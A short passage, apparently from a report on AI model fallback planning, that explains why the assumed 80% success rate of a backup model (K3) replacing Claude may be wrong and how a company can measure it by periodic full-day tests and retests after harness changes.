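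The assumed 80% is the number most likely to be wrong, because instructions written for Claude may work badly with K3. A company can measure the real figure by sending a full day's work to the backup every few months and counting the tasks that fail. It should also test again after any large change to the harness, since a backup that worked in March may not work with tools added in June.
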